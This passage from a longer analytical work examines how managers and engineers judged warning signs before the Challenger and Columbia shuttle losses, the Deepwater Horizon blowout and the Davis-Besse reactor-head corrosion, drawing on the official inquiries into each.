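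Edward Tufte, an authority on the display of data, blamed Thiokol's engineers for failing to make this case. He argued in *Visual Explanations* that none of their 13 charts properly related damage to temperature, and that a single graph of all the flights would have stopped the launch. In a reply, Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues pointed out that the engineers did not know the temperatures of all the earlier launches and had tried without success to obtain them. The engineers were also worried about "blow-by", in which gas passes a ring that has not yet sealed, whereas Tufte's graph combined several kinds of damage, most of it erosion. His temperature axis also mixed the temperature of the rings with that of the air.

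The reply is a good defence of the engineers. Blow-by in a field joint had occurred on only two flights, at 53°F and 75°F, so a graph of blow-by against temperature would have looked as inconclusive as their argument did. They had to rely on how much worse the soot was on the cold flight, in January 1985, which Boisjoly had seen. The reply is a weaker defence of NASA and Thiokol, because nobody at either organization assembled the temperatures for all the flights in the year after that one. This could have been done, since the commission published a temperature for every flight within months of the accident.

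### The Rogers Commission and Vaughan

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed process in which the officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' objections, the launch constraint or its waivers. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "at the urging of Marshall", against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". A chapter of its report, "Pressures on the System", describes the strain of the launch schedule.

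Thiokol was also under commercial pressure, some of which the commission overlooked. *Power to Explore* reports that Thiokol's contract was due for renewal and that in December 1985 NASA had published rules for choosing a second supplier. Under the existing contract, Thiokol could earn a fee of up to 14% for low costs and prompt delivery but at most 1% for its safety record, although losing a shuttle would bring a large penalty. Thiokol's managers therefore had a motive to please NASA, but this doesn't show that they acted on it. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him.

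Vaughan instead emphasized that managers and engineers sincerely shared a mistaken belief in the joint while following NASA's rules. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the commission had heard from too few working engineers and had mostly ignored Leon Ray. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she said the commission's members had not understood the language NASA's managers used.

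Much of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly himself said that test results had made him comfortable with flying at normal temperatures. Thiokol's repair team briefed Marshall in mid-January 1986 without saying that flights should stop. *Power to Explore* likewise concludes that Marshall's managers kept quiet because they were confident, not to hide a danger. The book is NASA's own history and relies on what those managers said after the accident, but some of their statements were against their interest. Mulloy told a Senate committee that NASA had fallen into "group-think", and he later said that accepting the April 1985 damage was perhaps the fatal error.

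Her claim that they followed the rules is harder to accept in full. Mulloy said that a launch constraint required him only to check, before each flight, that the damage was still within past experience. But a 1980 Marshall letter kept a constraint in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. The Rogers Commission also cites a requirement to report constraints to the management level above Marshall, but managers at that level never learned of this one. NASA had loosened other reporting rules in 1983, so confusion may explain the omission. Mulloy and McDonald also disagreed about the temperature limit. McDonald understood that the whole motor had to be between 40°F and 90°F, which would have ruled out the launch. Mulloy applied the limit only to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald told him that this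 reading was "asinine", since the fuel would barely cool even after hours at 100 degrees below zero.

Boisjoly's complaint that Vaughan made the engineers sound like puppets has some support in the record. By July 1985 he had stated in writing that he no longer shared the belief she attributes to the group. In 1986, ten years before Vaughan's book, he testified that he felt management was "under a lot of pressure to launch", and McDonald said that having to prove the hardware was not ready had itself felt like pressure. Their statements describe a conflict more than a consensus. Vaughan's account explains the years of accepting erosion better than it explains the final night, when people with more authority overruled those who openly disagreed.

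### What one inquiry can establish

An inquiry can establish what people knew and when, especially from documents written before the accident. Those documents show, without relying on anyone's memory, that the acceptable amount of erosion rose from zero to 0.090 inches and that Thiokol had tested cold rubber by June 1985.

The causes of the launch decision are hard to establish. The Rogers Commission thought it unlikely that NASA would have launched if its senior officials had known all the facts. After the accident had killed seven people, William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. But headquarters had heard a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985 and had kept flying, which is a reason to doubt that more information would have been enough to prevent the launch.

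The study of one disaster cannot show how often the same behaviour ends safely. The commission did not collect cases in which engineers objected to a launch, lost the argument and turned out to be wrong. Without such cases, we cannot tell how much more dangerous a launch becomes when the burden of proof moves to those who want to stop it. NASA had formally accepted risks in many other parts of the shuttle, and most of those parts never failed.

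## Columbia and the foam strikes

NASA's design rules required that the space shuttle's external tank shed no debris during launch. The tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen at temperatures as low as −423°F (−253°C), and a layer of foam kept ice from forming on it. The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, hung beside the tank. Its heat shield was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. On 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam broke off the tank and struck the left wing of the orbiter Columbia. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

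Foam had been falling off the tank for more than 20 years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked why NASA had kept flying with a known problem that violated its own requirements.

### How foam loss became a maintenance matter

After the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said they would have found it hard to approve the launch if they had foreseen the shower of debris. But Columbia had landed safely, and so did later flights, which returned with an average of 143 marks each in their tiles. NASA had always expected flight to damage tiles and had budgeted for replacing them. Its managers came to see foam damage as part of this expected repair work, a "turnaround" issue that affected only how soon an orbiter could fly again.

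Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge that workers shaped by hand at the point where struts joined the orbiter to the tank. NASA used four labels for foam losses like these.

| Label | What NASA meant by it | Foam losses that received it |
|---|---|---|
| In-flight anomaly | A problem that a named part of NASA had to resolve, or prove harmless, before the next launch | Every loss from the ramp that NASA noticed before October 2002 |
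| In-family | A problem that NASA had already experienced, analysed and understood | Losses from other parts of the tank in 1993 |
| Accepted risk | A known and understood threat that nobody could eliminate and that was unlikely to recur | The ramp losses of June 1992 and October 2002 |
| No safety-of-flight issue | A known and understood condition that did not threaten the crew or vehicle | The ramp loss of June 1992, according to a different office |

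In 1992, a foam strike caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office classified it as an accepted risk, meaning a danger that NASA knowingly tolerates, while another classified it as having no safety-of-flight issue, meaning it was not a danger at all. Neither label really fit, because both required NASA to understand the problem, and its engineers had not established why the foam came off. An accepted risk was also supposed to be unlikely to happen again.

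"In-flight anomaly" was NASA's strictest label, but the agency gradually required less to resolve one. In 1983 it closed the anomaly for the first known ramp loss after workers repaired the orbiter, and the paperwork did not mention any correction to the foam. In March 1992 NASA for the first time launched a shuttle while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open.

The decline was interrupted in 1997, when Columbia returned with 109 marks longer than an inch and engineers classed the damage as outside past experience. They modified the foam over the next nine flights, then closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the board pointed out was roughly the level before 1997. The engineers had taken the unusual flight seriously, but they aimed to return foam loss to its usual amount, not to eliminate it.

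The board counted seven flights on which foam had come off the left ramp, including Columbia's last. Only 72 of the shuttle's 113 flights had photographs good enough to show such a loss, so foam came off on about 10% of the flights that could be checked. NASA had overlooked two of the seven until the board asked it to search its old photographs.

NASA had an estimate of the danger to the tiles. In 1990 the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck put the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, and attributed about 40% of that risk to debris. But their study did not cover the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, where the foam hit Columbia, so even a manager who used the best available figure would have left out the danger that destroyed the orbiter.

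### The decision after STS-112

The orbiter Atlantis launched on STS-112 on 7 October 2002. After 33 seconds, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the left ramp and tore a hole three inches deep in the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly.

Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, chaired the meeting that decided against this. He instead gave the tank project an "action", an instruction to find the cause of the foam loss and propose a correction. The report was due on 5 December, although the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled for 10 November. Managers later moved the deadline until after the planned return of STS-107, Columbia's last flight, which had slipped behind the other two in the schedule, so NASA flew both missions before the report was due.

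At the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October, the tank project argued for flying on the grounds that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that neither the design nor the process had changed. The claim about the design was wrong, because NASA had altered the ramp several times. In its slides, the project also described the probability of losing foam as "no higher/no lower than previous flights". Earlier flights had lost foam, so the comparison gave no assurance about the next one.

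NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. Its staff counted only the 61 flights since the previous known loss and treated the right ramp, which had no known losses, as being as likely to shed foam as the left. One loss from the 122 ramps on those flights would give a rate of just under 1%. But NASA already knew of four losses from the left ramp, which would have given a rate of nearly 6% over the 71 flights with usable photographs. At the board's later figure of 10%, there was a 19% chance that at least one of the next two flights would lose foam from that ramp.

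The reviewers sharply criticized the statement that foam had never been a safety issue, and NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, questioned the tank project's case. They then agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" and approved the launch. In doing so they acknowledged a danger, but nobody altered the tank or updated the hazard report that supposedly justified accepting it.

The decision not to declare the foam loss an anomaly also meant that it did not have to be discussed at the next readiness review, because NASA's rules required this for open anomalies but not for open actions. The documents from Columbia's review do not mention the loss.

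### The space station deadline

The International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had set out to restore its credibility with the White House and Congress. Its plan for doing so depended on launching a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. By late 2002 this meant launching ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In December managers estimated that Node 2 would be a month or two late, even with a third shift and work over the holidays, but they kept the target.

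STS-113 also had its own deadline. It was to bring home a station crew who would exceed their 180-day limit if the launch slipped beyond early December. Classifying the foam loss as an anomaly would have required the tank project to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, within about a month.

Senior managers told the board that there was no undue pressure, while many workers described a great deal of it. The board believed the workers but concluded only that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" the handling of both foam strikes. This caution seems right, because NASA had grounded the whole fleet that summer over a technical fault, despite the same deadline.

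The deadline made a delay more disruptive, which can justify requiring stronger evidence before stopping. The managers did not make that argument at the review. They claimed that the risk was no greater than before, so nobody had to defend exposing a crew to it to save a month or two on the station schedule.

### The requests for images

Photographic analysts noticed the strike on Columbia's wing on 17 January, the day after launch. They had never seen such a large piece of debris hit an orbiter so late in its ascent. One tracking camera had lost sight of Columbia, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts wanted the US military to photograph the orbiter in space. Their chairman, Bob Page, took the request to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the launch site.

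Meanwhile, engineers from NASA and its contractors formed the Debris Assessment Team. Under NASA's procedures, a strike outside past experience should have led to a "tiger team" directed by shuttle managers. The assessment team had no such status and received little guidance beyond a deadline. On 21 January its members agreed that they needed images too. Rodney Rocha, a co-leader of the team, emailed his engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, separately telephoned Lambert Austin, who was responsible for integrating the shuttle's systems.

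Hale and Austin both contacted the military, which began preparing to take pictures. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said no, and NASA cancelled Hale's request within 90 minutes of his making it on the morning of 22 January. Ham had not asked the Debris Assessment Team, and she later said she had not known that it wanted images. Rocha's email had gone to the engineering department instead of through the flight's chain of command, and shuttle managers regarded his request as a wish rather than a necessity.

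A contractor manager told the team that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". Most team members could not tell the board what the term meant. They wanted the images to find out how bad the damage was, but first had to establish that it might be serious. The board wrote that "NASA inverted this burden of proof". Rocha drafted an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers. The next day, a colleague offered to pursue the request through mission operations, but Rocha declined because he thought managers would refuse without definitive data.

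Without images, the team relied on a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Engineers had tested it on pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's stronger lower layer. A similar formula predicted that ice would penetrate the wing's front edge if it struck at more than 15 degrees. In one of the team's scenarios, foam struck the edge at 21 degrees, but the team judged that foam was too light to penetrate it. The team dismissed both alarming results on plausible but untested judgements, although the engineers' judgement was not enough to get them a photograph.

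On 24 January, so many engineers attended the team's briefing that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the flight, summarized the findings for Ham's team. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no safety-of-flight issue. Ham confirmed that the foam strike would mean only repairs after landing. The official minutes omitted the subject.

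Managers had some grounds for saying that nobody had told them Columbia was in danger. On 26 January Rocha himself reported that the last case studied showed no safety-of-flight issue, and colleagues agreed the next day, though most still wanted images. But managers knew that foam could be dangerous. When Ham asked on 22 January whether the foam's low density ruled out serious damage, Austin replied "NO" and listed the wing panels among the critical areas. Ham had reread the rationale for flying after STS-112 and called it "lousy". She was mainly concerned about the next launch, which NASA might have to delay if that rationale failed.

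### Whether the images could have helped

Ham did not pursue the images partly because she thought "there is not much we can do about it", but nobody had checked whether that was true. If it was, refusing made sense, since an inspection is useful only if a bad result would change what people do next. NASA studied the question after the accident and concluded that astronauts could have inspected the wing on a spacewalk. A repair in orbit would have been very risky, but the orbiter Atlantis might have rescued the crew. Workers could have prepared it by 10 February without skipping any necessary test, and Columbia's crew could have lasted until 15 February by conserving supplies.

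The board called the rescue "challenging but feasible" if managers had known for certain about the damage before the seventh day of the flight. NASA cancelled the request for images on the seventh day. Pictures might already have been too late for a rescue by then, so the delay in acting on Page's request of 17 January probably mattered more than the cancellation. Atlantis, the rescue shuttle, would have launched with the same foam problem.

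Getting images of Columbia would have been a comparatively small burden. Ham worried that turning the orbiter towards the cameras would interrupt experiments, but nobody asked the military how good the pictures would be or what they would cost. In 1988, by contrast, after debris from a booster struck Atlantis, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage on the second day of the flight with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm. Columbia carried no arm, so outside help was more valuable.

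### The comparison with Challenger

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had normalized foam strikes much as it had normalized damage to Challenger's O-rings. Because NASA had classed both problems as minor, it had not thoroughly tested O-rings in the cold or the effect of foam hitting the wing. This helps explain why engineers had so little evidence when managers expected them to supply data.

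The board also described several differences from Challenger. Before that accident, engineers at the booster's manufacturer had written increasingly urgent warnings about the joint. The board found no similar paper trail about foam. Tile damage had seemed normal from the beginning, whereas a damaged O-ring had at first surprised everyone. Normalization had probably gone further before Columbia's launch, since managers had less open disagreement to overrule. An auditor looking for suppressed warnings would have found little except the rejected advice to call the STS-112 foam loss an anomaly.

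The final decisions were also made differently. Challenger's managers and engineers had one evening, and 34 of them argued on a single call. During Columbia's flight they had 16 days, and hundreds of people learned of the strike by email. But the engineers were spread across several groups, and the Mission Management Team met only five times, although the rules required daily meetings. The extra time and wider knowledge did not help much when nobody presented the combined doubts to the people who could act on them. Safety staff, who had been absent from the Challenger call, attended the Columbia meetings and raised no objection.

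### What became of the reforms after 1986

The Rogers Commission had recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986, but according to the board, it lacked that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still got their funding from the programmes they were meant to check. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that NASA still "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". NASA never adopted the central funding that the auditors proposed.

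NASA had other safeguards but later lost them. In 1996, to save money, it began handing most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance. NASA cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half and lost much of its own safety expertise. An outside safety panel reported that year that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, a different review team warned that cost-cutting was weakening risk control and that managers were using past success to justify accepting more risk.

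The board concluded that management had "undone" the changes made after Challenger. This is accurate for inspections and oversight, but NASA had never fully established the independence that the Rogers Commission wanted. One reform even helped to hide the foam problem. After Challenger, NASA introduced the "in-family" label so that unfamiliar faults would receive more attention. Familiar faults therefore received less, including foam loss, which was familiar because NASA had never stopped it.

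The board cited research on why organizations slip back after a disaster. They spend heavily on safety at first, but as memories fade, outside pressure leads them to shift money and attention back to output. NASA flew 87 missions without a major loss in the 17 years between the two accidents, and its many reforms gave people another reason to believe the shuttle was safe. Such forgetting is not inevitable. From 1996 the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people, while NASA made little use of its own accidents in training new engineers and managers.

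## Deepwater Horizon and the failed pressure test

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The oil company BP was in charge of the Macondo well. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton had pumped the cement that was supposed to seal the bottom of the well. About two hours before the explosion, the people on the rig finished testing that seal and judged the test a success, even though it showed a leak.

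The crew at Macondo accepted an alarming pressure-test result within about three hours, whereas NASA took years to accept damaged O-rings and falling foam. The accident is therefore a good test of whether the idea of normalization applies to decisions made so quickly. The fullest account is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, written by a team under the lawyer Fred Bartlit.

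### What the test was for

BP had finished drilling and planned to bring in another rig later to prepare the well for production. Until then, the well had to stay sealed. During drilling, a column of heavy fluid called mud had held back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of it with seawater, which is lighter. After that, only the cement would keep oil and gas out of the well. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, could still close the well, but only if somebody noticed a leak in time.

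A negative pressure test imitates these conditions while the crew can still put the mud back. The crew pumps seawater into the upper part of the well, closes the blowout preventer so the mud above it no longer presses down, and releases the remaining pressure. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing more flows out. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas is leaking in. Two other tests that day had gone well, but neither could check the cement at the bottom.

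The crew could read the pressure through the drill pipe, which hung inside the well, or through the kill line, a narrow pipe running from the rig to the blowout preventer. The two readings should have matched, because the pipes were like two straws in the same glass of water, as Bartlit's team put it.

### The evening of 20 April

Preparations began at about 3 p.m. The crew pumped a buffer fluid, or spacer, between the mud and the seawater to keep them apart. For the spacer, BP had chosen leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. BP believed that once the material had been through the well, the company could legally dump it overboard instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The supplier warned that the material could congeal in narrow openings. BP used 454 barrels, more than twice the usual amount of spacer, and some of it ended up below the blowout preventer.

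| Time | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the blowout preventer's rubber seal around the drill pipe | Drill pipe at 2,325 pounds per square inch (psi), about 700 too high |
| 4:58 p.m. | Tried to release the pressure | Fell only to 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 |
| 5:26 p.m. | Tried again after tightening the seal | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 psi |
| 5:53 p.m. | Released the pressure through the kill line | Drill pipe fell almost to 0, then rose to 1,400 psi |
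| From 6:40 p.m. | Tested the kill line instead | Kill line at 0 with no flow for 30 minutes, drill pipe still at 1,400 psi |

At about 5:10 the crew saw fluid leaking down past the rubber seal, which was a possible innocent explanation for the first readings. They tightened the seal, but the pressure built up again. The attempt at 5:26 also released about 15 barrels of water. A sealed well would have released three to five, but nobody had calculated how much to expect.

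The rise to 1,400 psi worried people. According to BP's witnesses, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed down on the rubber seal and raised the pressure below it. Anderson told BP's two representatives on the rig, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, that "this happens all the time". The driller, Dewey Revette, said he had seen it too. Every industry expert who spoke to Bartlit's team said no such effect exists. Even if the effect were real, releasing the pressure would have removed it, and it should also have shown up in the kill line.

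Vidrine insisted on a second test, using the kill line, partly because BP's federal permit specified that line. When the kill line stayed at zero, Vidrine kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. Eventually everyone accepted the kill line's reading. But the drill pipe and the kill line led to the same space, so one reading had to be misleading, and nobody found out which. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concluded that spacer had probably plugged the kill line. Bartlit's team thought this possible but could not rule out other causes, such as a closed valve. According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), releasing the drill pipe's pressure once more at the end would probably have revealed the leak.

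The crew went back to replacing mud with seawater. Oil and gas flowed into the well for almost an hour before anyone recognized it. At about 9:30 the crew stopped the pumps to discuss an odd pressure reading. By 9:43 mud was shooting onto the rig floor, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

The pressure records are solid evidence, but the accounts of the conversations are less certain. Anderson and Revette died, Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to investigators, and Transocean disputes what BP's witnesses said. Those witnesses had a reason to attribute the bladder effect theory to Transocean's men. However, their three accounts agree, and Kaluza was still defending the theory in an email several days later, which suggests he believed it.

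### Time, money and the cancelled inspection

By then Macondo was at least 38 days behind schedule. BP had spent more than $142 million on a well budgeted at $96 million, and renting the rig cost about $533,000 a day. BP kept a database of the rig's fastest time for each task, and it credited managers for speed and low cost in their performance reviews. It ranked safety first in those reviews but measured it mainly by injuries, which are a poor guide to the chance of a blowout.

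Bartlit's team listed nine decisions that increased the risk when a safer alternative was available. Seven may have saved time, and the effect of the other two was unclear. This does not show that BP always chose speed, because the list left out decisions that reduced risk. On 9 April, for instance, BP stopped drilling more than 2,000 feet short of its target because going deeper might have fractured the rock.

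One of the seven was the decision to cancel an inspection of the cement. BP had flown technicians from another contractor, Schlumberger, to the rig to examine it with instruments. On the morning of 20 April, BP sent them home because no fluid had escaped into the rock during cementing. This was a good sign about the rock, but it did not show that the cement had sealed the well. Bartlit's team acknowledged that most operators would have left the inspection until later, but thought BP should have inspected the cement before then because this job was unusually difficult and BP had put no second barrier behind the cement.

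The inspection would have cost about $128,000 plus eight hours of rig time, roughly $300,000 in total. BP's own 2009 risk assessment put the financial impact of losing control of a well at $1 billion to $5 billion. Even at the lower figure, the inspection was worth paying for if it had more than about a 1 in 3,000 chance of preventing a blowout. Repeating the pressure test would have taken about five hours, or $110,000 of rig time, so a chance of about 1 in 9,000 would have been enough. BP could not recover the 38 lost days, so they did not change these calculations, though they may have made another delay feel more expensive than it was.

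Bartlit's investigators were certain that the cement had failed, and they called the mishandled test a major contributing factor in the blowout. They could not establish why the cement failed, but two things had made failure more likely. Halliburton's own laboratory tests had indicated that the mixture was unstable, and BP had used only six of the devices that keep a pipe centred in its hole, although a Halliburton engineer had recommended 21.

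Nearly all witnesses denied feeling any unusual pressure to hurry. Bartlit's team still considered it "a reasonable inference" that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or not. The team found little sign that deadlines for the rig's next two jobs had added to the pressure. Most of the evidence about cost relates to BP's onshore managers, but the people on the rig decided to accept the test without consulting them.

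### Two earlier warnings

On 8 March 2010, the Macondo well had a "kick", an unwanted flow of fluid or gas into the well, and the crew took about 30 minutes to notice it. They closed the well, but the drill pipe stuck, and BP had to cut it and drill around the blockage. Several of the same people, including Revette, were on duty on 20 April.

BP took this warning seriously. Within ten days it told its drilling staff in the Gulf to discuss any sign of changing pressure, however subtle, and not to be afraid of false alarms. John Guide, who supervised the well from Houston, told BP's representatives on the rig to "up their game". He also asked Transocean's rig manager how the crew could get better at recognizing hazards, and the manager replied that nobody could think of anything they were not already doing. Guide later conceded that the extra vigilance lasted only until the negative pressure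 test. BP's advice had focused on drilling, which the crew had finished before the test.

The other warning came from a Transocean rig in the North Sea. On 23 December 2009 its crew was replacing mud with seawater after a successful negative pressure test when a barrier in the well failed. Mud spewed onto the rig floor, but the crew closed the well in time. The near miss led to 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million. Transocean warned in an internal presentation that "tested barriers can fail" and that the good test result had "blinkered" the crew.

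Only supervisors in the North Sea heard that presentation. On 5 April Transocean posted a short advisory on an electronic platform that the Deepwater Horizon's crew could use, but did not tell them about it. On 14 April it sent a fuller advisory, but only to North Sea staff. Bartlit's team found no evidence that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had seen either advisory. This is a clear case of structural secrecy, because Transocean understood the danger and had no apparent wish to hide it.

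Transocean argued that the North Sea incident was irrelevant because it involved a different kind of barrier and stage of work. Bartlit's team dismissed these differences as cosmetic. A more important difference is that the North Sea crew relaxed after a good test result, while the Macondo crew explained away a bad one. The advisory would probably have helped more in the two hours after the test, when the crew needed to watch for a leak, than during the test.

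### Years of drift or one evening?

The Macondo crew went through the first steps of Vaughan's cycle. They recognized that the 1,400 psi pressure needed explaining, discussed it at length and agreed to go on. The well blew out the same evening, so their decision could not become a precedent as NASA's decisions did after each safe return.

Anderson's remark that the bladder effect happened all the time is the best evidence of a longer history. The effect is not real, but if crews had blamed it for unexplained pressure on earlier wells and come to no harm, Macondo would be the end of a drift much like NASA's. Pressure records from the rig's previous tests could help settle this. They would be difficult to compare, though, because the U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that the crew had used at least six different procedures since August 2007. Anderson is dead, so without such records the case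 for a longer history rests on BP witnesses' recollections of his remark.

There is firmer evidence of long-standing weaknesses in how BP managed risk. In 2008 an internal review of its Gulf operations found that staff did not fully understand major hazards and were missing signals that came before incidents. Yet all nine decisions listed by Bartlit's team date from the last weeks of work on the well. Engineers dealt with each problem separately and then moved on. One wrote about the centring devices, "But who cares, it's done, end of story," and added that the cement would probably be fine.

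Deepwater Horizon fits Rasmussen's account of layered protection better than Vaughan's cycle, because no single omission had a visible effect. An engineer could regard the cement inspection as unnecessary because a pressure test would follow, and the crew could relax after the test because the blowout preventer was still there.

The crew's acceptance of the test result is better described as rationalization. Bartlit's team thought the crew had assumed from the start that the cement was sound and "kept running tests and proposing explanations until they convinced themselves". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cautioned against calling the signs obvious, since investigators knew the outcome and had modelled the well in detail. That is a good defence of the crew's conduct in the last hour, when other work on the rig was distorting the data, but a weaker defence of how they handled the test, because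 they had seen the crucial pressure reading and knew it was odd.

### No written definition of a pass

Neither BP, Transocean, nor the industry had a standard procedure for the test, and federal rules did not require it. BP's first plan for leaving the well, circulated on 12 April, omitted the test. A drilling mud engineer gave the most detailed instructions, which specified how much fluid to pump but not how to interpret the result. Kaluza later admitted that they had not discussed what to do if the test failed.

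Kaluza, Vidrine and the BP engineer who planned the work all described a successful test as one with no flow. The kill line passed by that informal rule. A written rule that pressure must not rise in either pipe would have made the result a failure, whatever anyone thought of the bladder effect. The crew settled on a standard after seeing the results, unlike NASA, which had stretched a written one. The lack of a standard set in advance also makes Vaughan's definition hard to apply, because nobody at Macondo had calculated an expected pressure to compare with the reading.

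A written rule can also mislead. The permit called for testing on the kill line, which helped justify the second test, and that test gave false reassurance. A better rule would have required testing both the drill pipe and the kill line, stated the expected pressures, and treated any unexplained reading as a failure. Whoever wanted to continue would then have had the burden of proof.

The crew also needed to know when to ask for help. BP's managers said they would have expected a call about such a reading, but they could not point to any policy that required one. Guide and three colleagues told Bartlit's team that they would have insisted on more testing. An email exchange from the week after the blowout makes their claim believable, even though they made it in hindsight. When Kaluza's explanation of the bladder effect reached Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, he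 replied with several lines of question marks. O'Bryan had been on the rig during the test with a visiting group of executives, but nobody had asked his opinion.

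## Regulators who hesitated to order a shutdown

The people who judged the warnings at NASA and on the Deepwater Horizon also had schedules to meet. Regulators have no launch or well of their own to finish, but two American cases suggest that they can hesitate to order a shutdown too. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run past the date by which its staff had wanted an inspection. In 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's 737 MAX keep flying after a crash while Boeing redesigned the software involved.

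### Cracks at similar reactors

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor, which holds its fuel and cooling water in a thick steel vessel. The vessel's lid, called the head, has 65 to 70 holes with a tube, or nozzle, welded into each. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four reactors. Cracks along the length of a nozzle did not worry the NRC much, because they would normally leak long before anything worse happened. But at two reactors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, some cracks ran around the nozzle. Such a crack could grow until the pressure inside the vessel blew the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

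In August 2001 NRC wrote to the operators of all 69 reactors of this type. It classed 12 of the reactors as already cracked or highly susceptible to cracking, and asked their operators to inspect them by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), by the agency's internal Inspector General, is the fullest account of what followed. NRC staff told the Inspector General that they had chosen the date for practical reasons, since it gave companies five months to arrange a shutdown and book one of the few teams that could do the work.

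By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an agreed date. Its operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. It argued that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might affect the winter electricity supply and would expose inspectors to more radiation. But all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and three had the more dangerous kind of crack.

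### The order and the compromise

On 16 November NRC's director of reactor regulation sent his superior a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. In his covering memo he called it "unacceptable" for a plant to run beyond that date without the inspection. NRC's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the agency's commissioners on 21 November. In its 28-year history, NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after control-room staff fell asleep on duty in 1987.

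The commissioners' assistants wanted to know why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not in the first week of January. The staff could not say, because the date had no technical basis. This seemingly rigorous question could be used to reject any deadline, since one more day never adds much risk. Reviewers who compare each step only with the previous one have the same difficulty.

Around 27 November, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked what the company could offer instead. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned. Until then, it would run the reactor slightly cooler to slow any cracking, do less maintenance on backup systems so they stayed available, and assign an operator to respond to a leak.

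NRC staff debated the offer for several hours on 28 November and voted on whether to accept it or issue the order. Three people supported the order. In a second vote, the manager in charge asked whether a nozzle was likely to blow out before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was not, and NRC never issued the order.

The second question was much easier to answer in FirstEnergy's favour, because someone who thought there was a 5% chance of losing a nozzle could honestly have called the loss unlikely. Few people would run a reactor at that risk.

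### The cavity

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February as agreed. The Inspector General reported cracks in five nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go all the way through. This was less damage than NRC staff had allowed for.

During repairs, however, workers found a hole in the head itself, about five inches long and six inches deep. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away the surrounding steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water.

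The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, investigated NRC's role. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that the lining had bulged and showed signs of cracking. NRC estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

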